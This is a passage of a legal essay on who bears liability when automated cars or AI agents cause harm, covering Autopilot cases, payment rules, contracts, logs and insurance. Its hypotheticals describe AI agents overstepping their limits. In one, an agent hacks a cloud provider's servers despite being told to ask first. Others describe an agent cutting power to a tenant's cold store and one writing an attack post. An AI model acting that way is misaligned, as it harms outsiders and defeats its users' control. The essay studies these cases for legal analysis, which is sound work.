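Suppose McGee had also been hurt, with losses of $1 million, and the jury had used the same percentages. He could have collected $330,000 from Tesla in California, or in Florida in 2019, when the state still let victims recover regardless of their share of the fault. In most other states he would have received nothing, because his 67% share is over the threshold for recovery. Florida has also had a threshold since 2023.

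Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so the typical claim is the driver's, which these thresholds are most likely to bar. This seems especially harsh if the product encouraged the driver's carelessness. A jury can accept that Autopilot made drivers complacent and still count that complacency towards the driver's 67% share of the blame.

The same could happen to the warehouse owner if the owner's own food were in the cold store. An owner with 60% of the fault would collect nothing from the developer in a state with a fault threshold. A tenant with 10% of the fault could sue over the same order and recover most of the loss.

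### Verdicts for Tesla

Tesla won two earlier trials in California in 2023, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. In the first, a Model S had swerved into a curb and injured its driver. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers about the system and that the driver's distraction was to blame.

The second followed a crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at 65 miles an hour and hit a palm tree, killing him and seriously injuring his two passengers, one of them a child. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found, nine to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect. But the court had asked it only about a manufacturing defect affecting the steering, not whether Autopilot's design led drivers to misuse it, which was the main argument in *Benavides*.

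Neither jury found a defect, so neither had reason to set percentages of fault. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, thought both verdicts showed that jurors still treated the human driver as "where the buck stops". The Florida jury partly agreed, since it put two thirds of the responsibility on McGee. It may have found it easier to hold Tesla liable too because the money would go to two bystanders rather than the careless driver.

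A driver who overrides the system completely has a weaker case. In July 2026 the NTSB reported on a Tesla Model 3 that ran into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee had pressed it no more than 20% of the way, and his car kept steering itself. It would be much harder to argue that the Texas driver was relying on Autopilot, though the victim's family could still ask why a car with sensors should carry out a command to accelerate into a house.

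### What settlements hide

Most claims end before a jury decides them. In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway with Autopilot on. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". He had also let the family sue over statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, including that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. A trial might have established how far a company's marketing can shift fault from the user to the company. Tesla had settled another claim in June, over a pedestrian's death involving its Full Self-Driving system, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

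The terms of the Mendoza settlement are confidential, but even a published sum would be weak evidence of fault. A company might pay $10 million because it is sure to lose a claim worth that much, or because it sees a 10% chance of losing $100 million. It may also pay extra to keep its engineers and chief executive off the witness stand.

Settlements also make the remaining verdicts less representative. If a company settles the claims it expects to lose, juries will mostly see cases in which the user behaved badly, and the verdicts will make users look more at fault than they usually are. *Benavides* may be an example. Tesla presumably refused the $60 million offer because a speeding driver looking for his phone seemed easy to blame. Estimates of an AI developer's usual share of fault will have the same problem if they are based on reported cases.

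### Prosecutions of drivers

A civil jury can divide responsibility, but a criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty. In two well-known American cases, prosecutors charged only the driver.

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and watch, but police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and criticized Uber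 for doing too little to prevent it.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of probation. Her case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well. Vasquez neglected her job, but the job was to watch the road for hours while a machine drove, and Uber had designed both the job and the machine. A night porter whose employer requires them to use a badly configured AI agent would be in a similar position.

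In the other case, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot near Los Angeles in December 2019 when his Tesla left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a car, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years of probation in 2023. Because both drivers accepted plea deals, no jury decided how much the automation reduced their guilt.

### Claims over driverless cars

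A person injured by a driverless car will naturally blame the company that runs it, but other people may also be partly at fault. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over is usually sensible.

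Of these crashes, this one probably has the most in common with the cold store, because the system followed a reasonable general rule and caused serious harm by doing so. But Cruise's engineers had written the rule, so nobody could blame a user's wording. Cruise settled with the woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, so no jury had to divide the fault between the company and the driver who hit her first.

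In an earlier case, from 2018, the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors after a collision with a Cruise test car that had a human backup driver. He alleged negligence in how the car had driven, rather than a product defect. A jury could therefore have compared the software with a careful human driver, much as it might compare the cold-store agent with a careful caretaker. General Motors settled this claim too.

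Passengers can also contribute to an accident. In 2025 the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo after a passenger getting out of one of its robotaxis opened a door into her path. A robotaxi passenger has far less influence over the vehicle than the warehouse owner had over the agent, but a dispute over a driverless car can evidently still involve a person's actions.

### Laws that decide in advance

Britain has passed two laws to settle some of these questions before a crash happens. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

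The Act still takes account of human fault. Victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident receive less, as in an ordinary claim. The insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let the car drive itself when it was inappropriate to do so. This second rule concerns the decision to delegate, which is also one of the main complaints against the warehouse owner.

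Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each car that the government authorizes as self-driving must have a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from the car's driving, but must take over if the car gives proper notice. The Act also makes it a crime to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

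Neither Act's rules for self-driving cars would cover a car like McGee's, because Autopilot requires a driver to monitor it. But victims of the same crash in Britain would probably have collected their full compensation anyway. They could have claimed all of it from the driver, whose compulsory insurance has no upper limit for injuries.

In Germany, the keeper, the person who runs the car and has to insure it, is strictly liable to people the car injures, whether a human or a computer was driving. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Since 2017, German law has let the driver of a highly automated car look away from the road, but they must take over immediately when the system prompts them to or when circumstances make the need obvious. The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated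 driving system caused the harm.

Both countries let the victim seek compensation first through someone who must have insurance, without having to argue about software. The insurer can raise the software with the manufacturer later. This works because the state registers every car and requires insurance for it. Nobody has to register or insure a building-management agent, so a similar law for the cold store would first have to create those duties.

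### How good is the comparison?

McGee gave his car a much clearer command than the warehouse owner gave the agent. Pressing the accelerator means "go faster", and nobody at the trial needed to interpret it. The case still somewhat resembles literal misexecution. In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no other car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'". One could reply that a driver who wants to travel at 62 miles an hour does not want to hit a parked Tahoe, just as an owner who wants to save power does not want to ruin a tenant's food. But design and long habit fix what a pedal means, and the dashboard had displayed a message about the brakes. In the cold store case, a jury would first have to decide how a reasonable reader would have understood "everything not in use".

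Traffic law also made McGee's conduct easier to judge. He ran a stop sign, and the parties agreed that he had not done what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do. To judge Tesla's design, the *Benavides* jury could compare it with a rival's and with the NTSB's recommendation. No law specifies how precisely people must word their instructions to an AI agent, and there isn't much of a standard for the agent either. In a dispute over the cold store, each side would probably have to pay experts to say what a careful owner or developer would have done.

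The car's data was also unusually precise. It showed, for example, that Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. An agent's records could show just as precisely which switch it operated and when, but they might not show why it took a closed door as a sign of disuse. Even in *Benavides*, the data did not establish whether the emergency braking was off.

The parties also disputed access to the crash data. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. The judge had earlier rejected a claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, as Tesla noted in its motion. A tenant suing an AI developer could have the same trouble getting data.

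However, McGee had seconds to look up, while the owner had all of Friday night to read the agent's list. This makes the owner's failure to check harder to excuse, even though the owner had only typed a vague sentence and McGee had ignored dozens of warnings.

### What carries over to the cold store

Given these differences, the split of 67% for the owner and 33% for the developer is a poor starting point. It comes from one jury, in a case about a death, and an appeals court may still overturn it. The punitive damages are an even worse guide, because a developer that left an approval setting off would owe them only if its conduct was far worse than ordinary carelessness, for example if it had known that the agent regularly shut down freezers and had hidden this from customers.

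Bloom's reasoning about causation is more useful. McGee admitted that the crash was avoidable and that he should have been watching, but Tesla still had to defend its design. Similarly, the owner's admission that the order was badly worded should not end the tenant's claim against the developer if the developer could have expected orders like it.

The case also suggests that courts will compare what a product's instructions forbid with what the product allows. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to certain roads, but the software did not enforce the restriction. An AI developer's defense would have the same weakness if its manual said "do not use with refrigeration" but its agent would still cut power to a circuit labeled "cold store". The defense would also be weak if the developer advertised that its agent "understands what you mean" and then blamed a customer for being vague.

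Records of earlier use could hurt either side. Tesla had data on McGee's 23 strikeouts, which made his conduct look worse but also made it harder for Tesla to claim that his inattention was unexpected. If the developer's records showed that the agent had often switched off equipment by mistake and that this owner never read its lists, a jury could hold both facts against the developer as well as the owner.

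The tenant's claim would be less sympathetic than the Florida victims' claims. Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and did nothing wrong, so the jury had to consider only the fault of McGee and Tesla. The tenant ignored an alarm and would have to share the fault with the owner and the developer.

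## Contracts, payment rules and records of the instruction

Few disputes over AI agents are likely to reach a jury, as *Benavides* did. In most cases, a contract, payment rule or insurance policy will assign the loss before anyone works out who was at fault.

### Caps and indemnities

Clyde & Co report that the UK taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability among the companies behind an AI system. Much of this division depends on indemnities and on liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users in the United States limited its total liability to $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, far less than the price of a $31,000 sponsorship.

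A developer may ask its business customers for an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other party, typically for claims that outsiders bring. Clyde & Co add that the developer of a general-purpose model may try to exclude liability for a customer's particular use of it and make the deployer responsible for testing and oversight.

Suppose the warehouse owner pays the product developer $6,000 a year, and a court holds the two jointly and severally liable for the spoiled food. The shares of blame are still 10% for the tenant, 50% for the owner and 40% for the developer.

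| Contract between owner and developer | Owner bears | Developer bears | Tenant bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer's liability capped at one year's fees | $84,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner indemnifies developer | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Owner indemnifies developer but is insolvent | $0 | $90,000 | $10,000 |

If the cap covers claims for contribution, the owner pays the tenant $90,000 and can recover only $6,000 of the developer's share. Courts tend to want clear wording before they let a company use an indemnity to pass on the cost of its own carelessness.

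The tenant's column never changes because the tenant agreed to none of these terms. IMDA explains that under the doctrine of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only its parties. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as saying that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators". It also describes a discrimination case against the software company Workday. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable.

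The tenant did sign a lease, however. If the lease excludes the owner's liability for power failures, that clause could defeat the claim against the owner. It would not normally protect the developer, who is not a party to the lease.

### When a court will refuse to enforce a term

The owner may be able to challenge the cap on the developer's liability. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability for negligent damage to property by contract generally must show that the limit was reasonable when the parties agreed to it. Judges consider the parties' bargaining power and whether either could have bought insurance. The owner would argue that a cap of one year's fees is far too low for a product that can switch off refrigeration. The developer would reply that a landlord can insure against spoiled stock more easily than a software company can.

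Consumers have more protection under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A term does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in rights and obligations to their disadvantage. Neither Act lets a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, but they can refuse if a term is unconscionable (roughly, grossly one-sided and imposed on a weaker party who had no real choice). Courts in many states also refuse to apply caps to gross negligence.

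These rules only remove the worst contract terms. IMDA expects that if the allocation of risk is left to the market, parties with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of it. It thinks the problem is worse for AI agents than for other products because fault is so hard to prove.

### Was the ticket authorised?

Suppose a user with a meeting in Boston on Friday tells an agent, "buy the cheapest ticket to Boston". The cheapest ticket that week is for Thursday and non-refundable, and the agent buys it with the user's stored payment details.

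A court applying agency law would consider how a reasonable agent would have understood the request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) contrasts an express instruction, such as to buy two tickets for a named concert at up to $400 each, with "order my regular grocery order every Sunday", which implies some discretion. The Boston request also implies discretion, but a human assistant who could see the user's calendar would have no good excuse for choosing Thursday.

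What the user meant matters less in payment law. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But a consumer who gives someone else a card or password is normally responsible for the transfers that person makes until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), this holds even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The user would therefore have no claim against the bank for the ticket.

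The user probably gains nothing by arguing that an AI agent is not a "person" to whom anyone can give a card. If the agent is a tool, the user made the payment, and if the company behind the agent made the payment, the user gave that company the payment details.

The result can change with the method of payment.

| Payment | Main test | The Boston ticket |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Did the consumer give the agent access? | Authorised |
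| US credit card | Did whoever paid have actual, implied or apparent authority? | Probably authorised, though the user may dispute the purchase itself |
| US business payment order | Did the bank follow the agreed security procedure in good faith? | Binding, even if unauthorised |
| UK payment the user approves | Did the user consent in the form agreed with the bank? | Authorised |
| UK payment under a standing permission | Did the permission cover this payment? | Unclear |

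Credit-card customers in the United States can also dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The railway delivered what the agent ordered, so such a dispute should fail. But Goodwin warns that consumers have an incentive to describe regret about an agent's choice as a delivery problem, and that the merchant usually bears the loss when they succeed.

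The British rules come from the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which follow an EU directive. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) explains that users usually consent to a payment by authenticating it, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint, and that this binds them even if an AI system chose the goods. If the law required strong authentication and the bank did not apply it, the bank generally has to refund the customer.

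Consent can also cover a series of payments, which makes standing instructions harder to judge. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes an agent told to book the cheapest journey that meets a set of preferences, with nobody reviewing the individual purchase. The 2017 regulations contain one rule based on expectations. If a payment goes through the seller and the customer did not approve an exact amount, the customer can claim a refund when the payment exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. That would help someone whose agent paid $900 for a $60 ticket, but not someone whose agent bought a cheap ticket for the wrong day.

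Lawyers and the industry disagree about how much of this is settled. Goodwin calls the division of losses between customers and their banks "largely settled" in the United States. *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), by the banking software company Backbase, says that no one has a clean answer and that the gap is the bank's problem. The text of Regulation E supports Goodwin when the customer knowingly gave the agent access, but it is less clear when an attacker has taken control of the agent. In Britain, Ashfords report, a government consultation in July 2026 asked whether the law on authentication, consent and liability needs revising for payments by AI agents.

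### The claim against the company behind the agent

If the bank doesn't have to refund the user, the user can still complain to the company that provided the agent. Goodwin considers this the real area of risk, because no statute specifically settles it. Goodwin's example is a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could say that "usable in the real world" was an implied condition. The same argument works for the Boston ticket, since a cheap ticket isn't useful if it makes the user miss the meeting.

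The remedies may be poor. Coyle expects British law to treat many such errors as failures to perform a service properly, for which the usual remedies are a repeat performance or a price reduction. A partial refund of a monthly subscription would do little to compensate someone left with a useless ticket. The user would have a better case if the company had presented the agent's choices as neutral while designing it to favour sellers that paid the company more, because that could be misrepresentation.

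Card companies may resolve some of these disputes themselves. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists an American Express launch in April 2026 that included the first purchase protection for agents offered by a card scheme. Such protection would help with the Boston ticket only if its terms count an unintended but permitted reading as an error.

In the United States, the ticket's conditions can also bind a user who has never seen them. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a technical system for recording consent, adds that a service may change its terms while agents go on using it under the old ones. Goodwin suggests that agents analyse sellers' terms and alert users to unfavourable ones before buying. Making users review every set of terms would reduce disputes further but remove much of the reason for having an agent.

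### What a signed mandate records

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give sellers and banks proof of what a user had authorised. It relies mainly on mandates, which are digital records with cryptographic signatures that make any later alteration detectable. In the original version, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" listing the items and the price, while a user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance. The intent mandate describes the purchase in ordinary language and can add conditions, such as acceptable sellers, an expiry time and whether the purchase must be refundable. Mastercard has a similar system called Verifiable Intent, which FF News describes as a tamper-resistant record that consumers, merchants and card issuers can rely on.

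A signed cart showing "Thursday, non-refundable" would settle most of the Boston dispute against the user. An intent mandate containing only "cheapest ticket to Boston" would just prove that the user had used those words, which nobody denies. It would not settle whether the instruction covered a Thursday flight.

A mandate is more useful if the agent writes down how it interprets the instruction before the user signs. A restatement such as "Cheapest ticket to Boston, any day this week, refunds not required" would show the user the mistake in time to correct it. This benefit comes from the restatement, which an agent could provide without any cryptography. The signature matters later, when someone claims to have approved something different.

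Even a clear mandate does not always prevent a bad result. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined AP2 and several rival systems, one of which had reported more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. It found that steps that are each valid under a protocol can together produce an inconsistent outcome, partly because authorisation, payment and delivery may happen at different times and involve different companies.

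The protocol may not include other limits on an agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives an example in which a bank's agent and a corporate customer's agent settle a payment between themselves, while the credit agreement and the limits on each agent's authority are on paper or in systems that neither agent can read. The cold-store agent was likewise unable to read the lease.

### What the interaction log can prove

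The cold store case involved no payment, so the best evidence would be the interaction log, which is a time-stamped record of instructions, agent messages, tool calls and approvals. The log could show what the owner typed, which circuits the agent cut and when it posted its list. It could also show whether the agent requested the meter reading or only had access to it. If the agent received the reading and cut the power anyway, the tenant can argue that the product handled clear evidence badly; if it never requested the reading, the tenant can argue that the developer did not make it check.

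The log can't prove what the owner meant, although earlier messages may help. An owner who had often written "everything not in use" and never objected when the agent left the cold store on would have good evidence of a shared understanding that the phrase excluded it. The log also may not show why the agent read the instruction as it did, because many models' written reasoning can omit things that influenced the result.

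Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the log.

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected an outsider?

In the cold store case, the answer to all four questions is yes. The agent was pursuing the owner's goal by permitted means, but it should have asked before affecting the tenant. The questions are useful for distinguishing an agent that misread its instruction from one that abandoned its task. They are less useful for dividing the fault, because the third answer supports the tenant's case against the owner, who granted the permissions, and the fourth supports the case against the developer.

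The developer often controls the log because the agent runs on its servers, and so decides what to record and how long to keep it. The owner may see only the agent's messages. Yao would require whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records. If these records are missing or selective, a court could infer that complete records would have hurt that party's case, or make that party disprove the claim.

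This goes further than current American procedure. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should anticipate a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the records cannot be replaced, the court can remedy the harm to the other side. However, the court can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that routinely deleted logs after 30 days, before anyone complained, would usually face no penalty, so the tenant should ask both companies to preserve their records straight away.

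Yao's rule would give developers a much stronger reason to keep records, but it could punish them too heavily for losing data innocently. A fairer rule would limit the inference to what the missing record would have shown. For example, if the developer cannot produce the approval history, a court could presume that the agent never asked about the cold store, but not that the whole product was defective.

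### When an approval is too routine to count

Approval prompts prevent some mistakes, and they also help the developer dispute blame afterwards. If the owner had clicked "approve" before the agent cut the power, the developer would say that the owner made the final decision.

That argument is strong if the prompt read "The cold store is drawing power. Switch it off until Monday?" but weak if it read "Apply 23 changes?" An approval should shift responsibility only if the person could have recognised the mistake from what was on the screen, had time to consider it and was free to refuse. If the log shows that a user approved 40 requests in 20 seconds, nobody can plausibly claim that the user considered each one.

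The developer's own data may be even better evidence. If customers approve nearly every request, including most of the mistaken ones, the developer knows that the approval step is not working as a safeguard. Adding more prompts might improve the developer's legal position while making customers less likely to catch a mistake at each one, so courts should be wary of rewarding developers for the number of approvals they obtain.

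A blanket approval given in advance deserves even less weight. Yao thinks that a user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode may deserve a larger share of the fault, provided the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But a single permission prompt during set-up counts for little once an agent has been acting for weeks. Goodwin similarly advises companies that a checkbox is not enough, and that they should record what the consumer reviewed, when, and under what conditions.

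Payment law is less demanding. A British user who approves a payment with a thumbprint has normally authorised it, however inattentive they were. This rule suits banks, which need a quick and certain answer, but it is a poor test of whether the agent's developer took reasonable care. The owner's approval also would not count as the tenant's consent, although it might shift some of the fault from the developer to the owner.

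### What insurers cover

The cold-store tenant would probably claim on insurance first. A policy on the stock may cover spoilage, though the insurer might object that the tenant ignored the alarm. After paying, the insurer can usually take over the tenant's claim and pursue the owner and the developer, unless the lease prevents it. The owner's general liability policy would ordinarily cover accidental damage to a tenant's property. That type of policy would not ordinarily cover a purely financial loss such as the Boston ticket, but a technology company's policy for professional errors is more likely to.

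Some insurers now exclude AI from their cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If the owner's policy contained the broadest of these clauses, the insurer would argue that a language model had generated the command that cut the power. The owner could answer that a switch caused the damage, not anything the model wrote, but exclusions for harm "arising out of" something tend to be broad.

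In 2025 the start-up Armilla also launched a specialist AI policy through the Lloyd's of London market. As first described, it paid out when an AI system performed worse than it had when the insurer assessed it. A policy on those terms might not help in the cold store case, because an agent that has always guessed at vague orders has not got worse. Clyde & Co expect businesses to combine separate AI policies with additions to existing ones, and think insurers may give more weight to evidence of testing and human oversight when deciding whom to cover.

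Insurers worry most about many claims from one flaw. On the earlier figures, the product developer's customers would suffer about 20 losses of $100,000 a year. If the developer's policy had a deductible of $100,000 per event and each loss counted as a separate event, the insurer would pay nothing. If all 20 counted as one event because they came from the same flaw, the insurer would pay $1.9 million, or the policy's limit if that were lower. Clyde & Co expect insurers to find it increasingly hard to decide whether such losses are one event or many.

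## Proposals that keep fault or defect as the test

Contracts and insurance determine who bears many of these losses. But an outsider without insurance (as the cold-store tenant might be) still has to prove that somebody was careless or that the product was defective. Several scholars and legislators would keep that requirement and adapt it to AI agents, mostly by specifying what each party should have done.

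### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which two people building a shed, for example, each fit their plans to the other's and know that the other is doing the same. An AI agent can look like such a partner without sharing a plan. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction and would have courts identify the step at which the agent departed from what the user had authorized.

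| Type | Example | Closest legal comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step, as with a calculator | An ordinary product, which may be defective |
| Collaboration | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the agent gives advice and the user acts on it | A client and an independent contractor, or a professional relying on a consultant |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm, which nobody asked for | An employee on a frolic |

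Yao's four questions about the interaction log help to sort a harmful step into one of these types. The step is collaboration if a chain of smaller goals connects it to the user's goal, even if the user never authorized it. Otherwise it is drift, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. One incident can include both. The agent that published a "hit piece" was collaborating when it set out to blog about its work, but moved towards drift when it turned the blog into a personal attack.

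For collaboration, the developer's liability depends largely on a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which has four requirements. The product must describe any high-risk step and get the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or commit the user to significant spending. The product must also show how uncertain its advice is and where the advice came from, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. Yao argues for the standard on the grounds that a judge can check whether a product has these features without assessing the model itself.

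The cold store is a case of collaboration. The developer fell short of the standard by shipping the product with approvals off by default. Its main defence would be that the owner knowingly accepted the risk, but leaving a default unchanged is much weaker evidence of that than choosing an autonomous mode. The owner would probably bear less than the 50% assumed earlier.

However, the agent treated the room as unused, so it might not have flagged this step as high-risk if the product had left that decision to it. The confirmation step would have to depend on something simpler, such as the circuit's label. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may get used to clicking through confirmations.

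### The Davos loss and the independent contractor

Yao does not divide the Davos loss by percentage. The sponsorship counts as collaboration because it was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. If the product let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable. If Heyneman knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments, a court could reduce his claim because of his own negligence. In Yao's view, a general request for meetings does not give that authority.

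Heyneman never paid the $31,000, so his claim would be for the nearly 4,000 euros he did pay, less whatever attending was worth to him. Because this loss is purely financial, a negligence claim might fail regardless of what was in the log. He might then have to rely on his contract with the company that supplied the agent.

Yao's most debatable claim is that a user who sets only the goal is like someone who hires an independent contractor, and so should not automatically be liable for how the agent pursues that goal. The comparison is partly convincing, because Heyneman did not choose whom the agent contacted or what it offered, just as a homeowner does not usually choose how a roofer lays the tiles.

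But a right to control the work counts even if nobody uses it. An employer who tells a trusted employee to "sort out the heating" and goes home is still an employer. The warehouse owner could restrict the agent more than most people can restrict a roofer, but the developers controlled the model, so the test gives no clear answer.

The comparison also leaves the victim without a contractor to sue. If a roofer carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour's car, the roofer is liable and may well have insurance. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place and compares it to a company that gave the contractor dangerous tools without any limits. But a supplier of tools is normally liable only for carelessness or defective tools, so the tenant would still have to prove one or the other.

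Finally, the comparison could favour owners who give vague instructions. An owner who types "everything not in use" leaves the agent to decide how to do the job, and so gets a better defence than one who lists the circuits to cut. Yao limits this problem by reducing the claims of users who knowingly grant too much authority, and a contractor's client is in any case liable for giving a dangerously vague order. With those limits, the comparison changes little for the warehouse owner, who is not vicariously liable for software under current law. It is more useful as an argument against making users vicariously liable in future.

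### The Singapore hypothetical

IMDA convened a working group of more than 20 people from Singapore's legal community, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to test two liability regimes on an invented case. In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y, an AI agent that can operate a computer. Y's terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for those actions. Alice tells the agent to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step.

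One day Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document containing her details, but Z, the cloud provider that hosts it, is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers. This causes Z further downtime and exposes other people's data, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognized the hack as a high-impact step but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

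Under negligence, the group first considered what reasonable care might have required of each party.

| Party | Possible precautions | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose its weaknesses | It cannot anticipate every use |
| Tool provider | Block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Test for unsafe actions, build in human oversight and disclose remaining risks | It had already warned users in general terms |
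| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, and monitor it | She did tell it, and constant monitoring is a heavy burden |
| Z | Take standard security measures, and perhaps block agents | It had taken the standard measures |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". The victims would also have trouble establishing the other parts of a negligence claim. Y might not owe them a duty of care, because a duty to everyone its agent could affect would be close to a duty to the whole world. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, a more careful prompt from Alice would have made no difference, but such reasoning is not always accurate. A court might also decide that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that booking a class would lead to hacking. Some members replied that agents are known to behave unpredictably, so the companies should have foreseen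 that something unexpected would happen. The group accepted that every party might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and the others would bear their own losses.

Under strict liability, the victims could claim compensation from any member of a defined group, such as the model developer, Y and a business deploying the agent. These companies would then divide the cost among themselves, partly according to how much control each had. The law could require one of them to compensate the victims first, so that the victims wouldn't have to wait through a long technical dispute before being paid.

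The group disagreed about whether strict liability would be better. Some members liked that victims would not have to trace the harm to training, design or deployment. Others worried that companies would face unlimited claims, that users would become careless, and that careful companies would be treated the same as careless ones. Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the damages, or covering only losses within one or two steps of the agent's action. Under a one-step limit, Z could presumably recover damages, but the victims of identity theft might not.

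A negligence claim is easier to make in the cold-store case than in Alice's. Spoiled food is an obvious result of cutting power to the wrong circuit, a clearer order would probably have prevented it, and the lease makes it easier to show that the owner owed the tenant a duty of care. The tenant's claim against the product developer is less certain because the two had no direct relationship. Under strict liability, the tenant could collect $90,000 from either the owner or the developer if the group included the owner as deployer and the same 10% reduction applied for ignoring the alarm. A rule limited to consumer products would not help the tenant, because the building-management agent is a business product.

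### Objective standards

Some legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn that people could escape such rules by acting through AI. They would hold those who design, deploy or use AI to objective standards, which depend on how a reasonable person would have behaved. A court could presume that these people intended the foreseeable consequences of using the AI, or it could require them to take reasonable care to reduce its risks. Someone who took such care would have a defence under the second approach. Ayres and Balkin also count strict liability as an objective standard, so their proposal does not settle how demanding the law should be.

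Negligence is already an objective standard, so the tenant's ordinary claim would not change much. The presumption about intention would help more if the owner had been deliberately vague, because the tenant would not have to prove that the owner meant to ruin the food.

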